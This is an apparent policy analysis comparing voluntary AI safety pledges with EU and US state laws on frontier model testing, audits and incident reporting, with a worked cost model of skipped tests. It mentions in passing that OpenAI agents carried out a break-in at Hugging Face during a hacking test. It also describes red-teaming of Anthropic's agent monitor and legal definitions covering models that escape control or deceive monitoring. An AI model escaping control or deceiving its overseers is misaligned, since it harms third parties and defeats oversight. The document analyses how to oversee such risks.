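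Other parts of the declaration are firmer. Developers promise mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, where the summer's break-ins began. All the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they did, outsiders could compare companies much more easily than Wang and colleagues could. However, the declaration sets no deadline for these steps and no common limit on risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement.

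Counts of the signatories differ because the list kept changing. The first version, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's version, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omits Japan's Sakana AI, making nine countries and nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are on both lists. Google, Meta, the United States and China are on neither, although the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussions.

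Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had gone further in September, calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In Paris seven weeks later, governments and companies agreed only to support outside testing where appropriate.

The most recent pledge is the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting in Scotland with King Charles III. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that have agreed to them.

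### The case for voluntary arrangements

One argument for voluntary arrangements is that companies have already given reviewers access that no statute required. Anthropic let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking the system that monitors its internal agents, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face incident in its offices. Both visits went further in some ways than any of the new American laws will. For example, an Illinois auditor will be able to read a company's documents, but the law does not mention trying to defeat the company's live defences.

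Voluntary arrangements are also quick to set up. Seven companies agreed to the White House commitments about four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. METR began its work inside Anthropic 22 months before Illinois can require its first audit. A two-year wait is a serious drawback because new models can make a test obsolete within months.

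A third advantage is that companies and evaluators can change their methods as they learn. A law passed in 2024 might have required a particular multiple-choice virology test, and companies would now have to run it even though strong models have saturated it. Most of the people who know how to design a better test work for developers, a few non-profits or the government institutes. Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, work across several legal systems, and pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk.

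People may also be franker when an admission can't be used against them. OpenAI answered METR's questions about unreleased models under a confidentiality agreement. It also concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, and announced this the next day. Its lawyers would probably have wanted longer if the announcement had meant admitting a legal breach. Companies also sometimes act on what they find. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the White House accord.

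These points are good reasons to let people who understand the tests choose them, and to protect what companies tell evaluators in confidence. They are weaker reasons to let each company decide whether to be tested at all, because nearly all the examples come from two companies that chose to take part, Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The case against relying on them

Critics' first objection is that a careless developer can stay out of a voluntary scheme, which attracts companies that expect to do well in it or can bear the scrutiny. Google and Meta signed the White House accord but not the Paris Call. Even companies that take part keep discretion over when to use outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues collected the wording from three safety frameworks, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they use outsiders "as appropriate" and OpenAI says it does so "when available and feasible".

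Companies can also leave voluntary arrangements or rewrite their promises. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would be expensive, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to abandon it. Governments can interrupt voluntary access too, as happened in September when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI.

Confidentiality also disadvantages everyone who is not party to it. If a company tells an evaluator something alarming and the evaluator cannot publish it, customers and legislators will act as if it were not true. The public may even be worse off than if the company had made no promise, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a well-publicised commitment can give the impression that a company has changed its conduct when it has not.

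Finally, companies face no penalty for breaking these promises. Apple faced none for its 13% under the White House commitments. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

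Pascal underrates what has happened without those things, since evaluators have found real flaws and companies have fixed them. Companies that break their promises may also lose customers or staff, or be sued. Duball notes that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under a California computer-fraud law, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" before its share offering. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether such pressure is strong enough when a launch is at stake.

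### When it pays to finish the tests

A simple model shows why the answer can change from one launch to the next. Suppose that a company is deciding whether to finish its full set of tests or release a model early with a shorter set. If it cares only about its own profits, it will finish the tests when

D < pL + B,

where D is what the delay costs, p is the chance that outsiders find out about the skipped tests, L is what the company loses if they do, and B is what it gains from being trusted to test properly.

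The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose full testing takes three extra weeks and each week of delay costs $10 million in sales, so D is $30 million. If the company cuts the tests short, it has a 10% chance of being caught and losing $200 million in contracts and lawsuits, an expected cost of $20 million. Careful testing also brings in $15 million of business from banks and hospitals. The right-hand side is therefore $35 million, which is more than D, so the company finishes its tests.

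Now suppose a rival will release a similar model in two weeks. If the company waits three weeks, it will come second, and it expects to lose another $40 million as customers sign up with the rival. This raises the cost of the delay to $70 million, twice what the company gains by testing. The company now releases early, even though the model is no safer than before and its managers are no less honest.

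If nothing else changed, the chance of being caught would have to rise from 10% to more than 27.5% to reverse the decision. Alternatively, a rule could make both companies finish their tests. If the rival also had to wait three weeks, the company would no longer lose the extra $40 million, D would fall back to $30 million, and testing would pay again. This is a large part of the argument for a law that binds everyone, and it explains why a company that wants to be careful might reasonably support one.

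The model leaves out harm to people who are not customers, unless they can sue. If skipping the tests created an expected $500 million of harm to strangers who could not sue, the company's calculation would not change. The model also leaves out managers who would finish the tests because they think it right, as some surely would. Still, companies do face pressure to shorten testing. Duball relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives had pushed for faster testing months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the appropriate security checks did not take place.

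### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's AI Act has bound developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has this risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and must also reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. Developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, must still obey the act and show by other means that it does.

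Companies that sign the Code promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable by criteria they set themselves. They also report on those risks to the European Commission's AI Office. Charnock and colleagues quote the Code's requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This requirement is much firmer than the Paris wording, but a company can do without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early on and could not find any.

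The Commission also has powers that no American state has. It can evaluate a model itself, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026, a year after their duties did, so there has been little time to see how the Commission will use it.

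California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, to publish a report with each new model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. As amended in 2026, New York's RAISE Act has similar rules that start in January 2027, but it gives companies less time to report an incident. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Its definitions and thresholds closely match those in the other two states' laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

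| | EU act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main start dates | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Training threshold (operations) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Outside review | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | None required | None required | Annual compliance audit |
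| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The state laws address two of the excuses for missing system cards. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer must publish its report by the time it deploys a model. A company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, so calling a release experimental would not exempt it. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. The act also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including later fine-tuning, which leaves a company less room to decide that its new model isn't one.

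The report has to summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company could lawfully report that they took no part. The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or other serious crime unsupervised, or evading control. This definition would not cover a chatbot that gave dangerous advice to thousands of unhappy teenagers in separate conversations.

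The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. Illinois wrote its law to collect warnings, but the law might not have required a report of the Hugging Face break-in, the clearest warning of 2026. It counts a model's escape from control as a critical safety incident if the escape causes death or bodily injury, and counts other harm if it results from a catastrophic risk. The break-in injured nobody and, as far as anyone has reported, caused far less than $1 billion of damage. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's agents were in a test of hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether a similar incident would qualify.

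### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring audits. The duty applies to large frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a very powerful model but little revenue would be exempt.

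The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but important duties start a year later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the 2027 date, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also mention the later start. Under the statute, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency from 1 January 2027. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The duties to publish and follow a safety framework begin on 1 January 2028. The duty to hire an auditor begins on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

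The first auditors will have little history to examine because the framework and the audit become compulsory on the same day. A company has 30 days to publish its audit report after receiving it. The public may not see an assessment of a full year's compliance until 2029.

The rules on independence are better than those in most current evaluations. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must get all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, though the developer can require auditors to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. It can also redact the published report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, provided that it explains what kind of information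 it removed and why. The developer must send the state a copy of the report, but only the redacted version.

The act calls for an "audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section requires a company to have and follow a framework covering ten subjects, such as its danger thresholds, its use of outside evaluators and its handling of risks from internal use. The company sets the thresholds itself, so an auditor can find that it followed its framework without finding that its models are safe.

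A company that promises a demanding test can get a worse audit than one that promises an easy test, even if it learns far more about its model. Suppose one company's framework calls for a single easy multiple-choice virology test before each release. The company runs the test, publishes a summary and gets a clean audit, although the test could reveal little about the model. A second company promises a laboratory trial with 300 volunteers, but runs out of time and releases its model after 250. Its auditor has to consider whether this is a material deviation, and the state could fine the company for breaking its own framework.

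This gives companies a reason to promise less. They can also change their promises, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer could loosen a threshold just before a launch and explain why a few weeks later, and the main deterrent would be public embarrassment.

The audit should still be useful. The report must describe any material departure from the rules and the reasons for it. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. Governance is an area where the median company in the review by Stelling and colleagues did poorly. According to Brundage and colleagues, it takes a level 2 audit to establish that a company followed its own release rules, and in January 2026 they thought current practice had reached only level 1. If the auditors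 are thorough enough, Illinois could make this deeper kind of review routine for every large developer, including those that have never invited METR to review them.

The penalties are small. Under the bill that the Illinois General Assembly passed, a court can fine a company up to $1 million the first time it breaks its framework, skips its audit, makes a misleading statement about its compliance or fails to report an incident, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The maximum first fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

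A penalty of that size would hardly affect the invented company facing a rival's launch. At a 10% chance of being caught, a $1 million fine adds $100,000 to the expected cost of skipping tests, and the company needed another $35 million to make finishing them worthwhile. The audit could matter more. If it raised the chance of exposure from 10% to 30%, the expected cost of being caught would rise from $20 million to about $60 million. Together with the $15 million benefit of trust, that would exceed the $70 million cost of delay, and the company would finish its tests. Almost all of the deterrent would come from lost contracts and lawsuits after the state made the breach public. The audit would fail to deter the company if it had already rewritten its framework to allow the shorter tests, because there would then be no breach to find.

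The EU's fines affect the decision more directly. If the same company had revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million. A 10% chance of paying that would add $60 million to the expected cost, enough to change the decision without any audit. This assumes the Commission would impose the maximum, which regulators seldom do for a first offence.

Illinois's law may also not survive in its present form. Levi and colleagues note that the state enacted it against strong opposition from the Trump administration, and Congress has tried before to override state rules on AI. The act would let a company comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that Illinois has designated as equivalent, but only if the federal standard requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The September accord would not meet that test, because it promises an outside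 auditor but has no way to enforce the promise.
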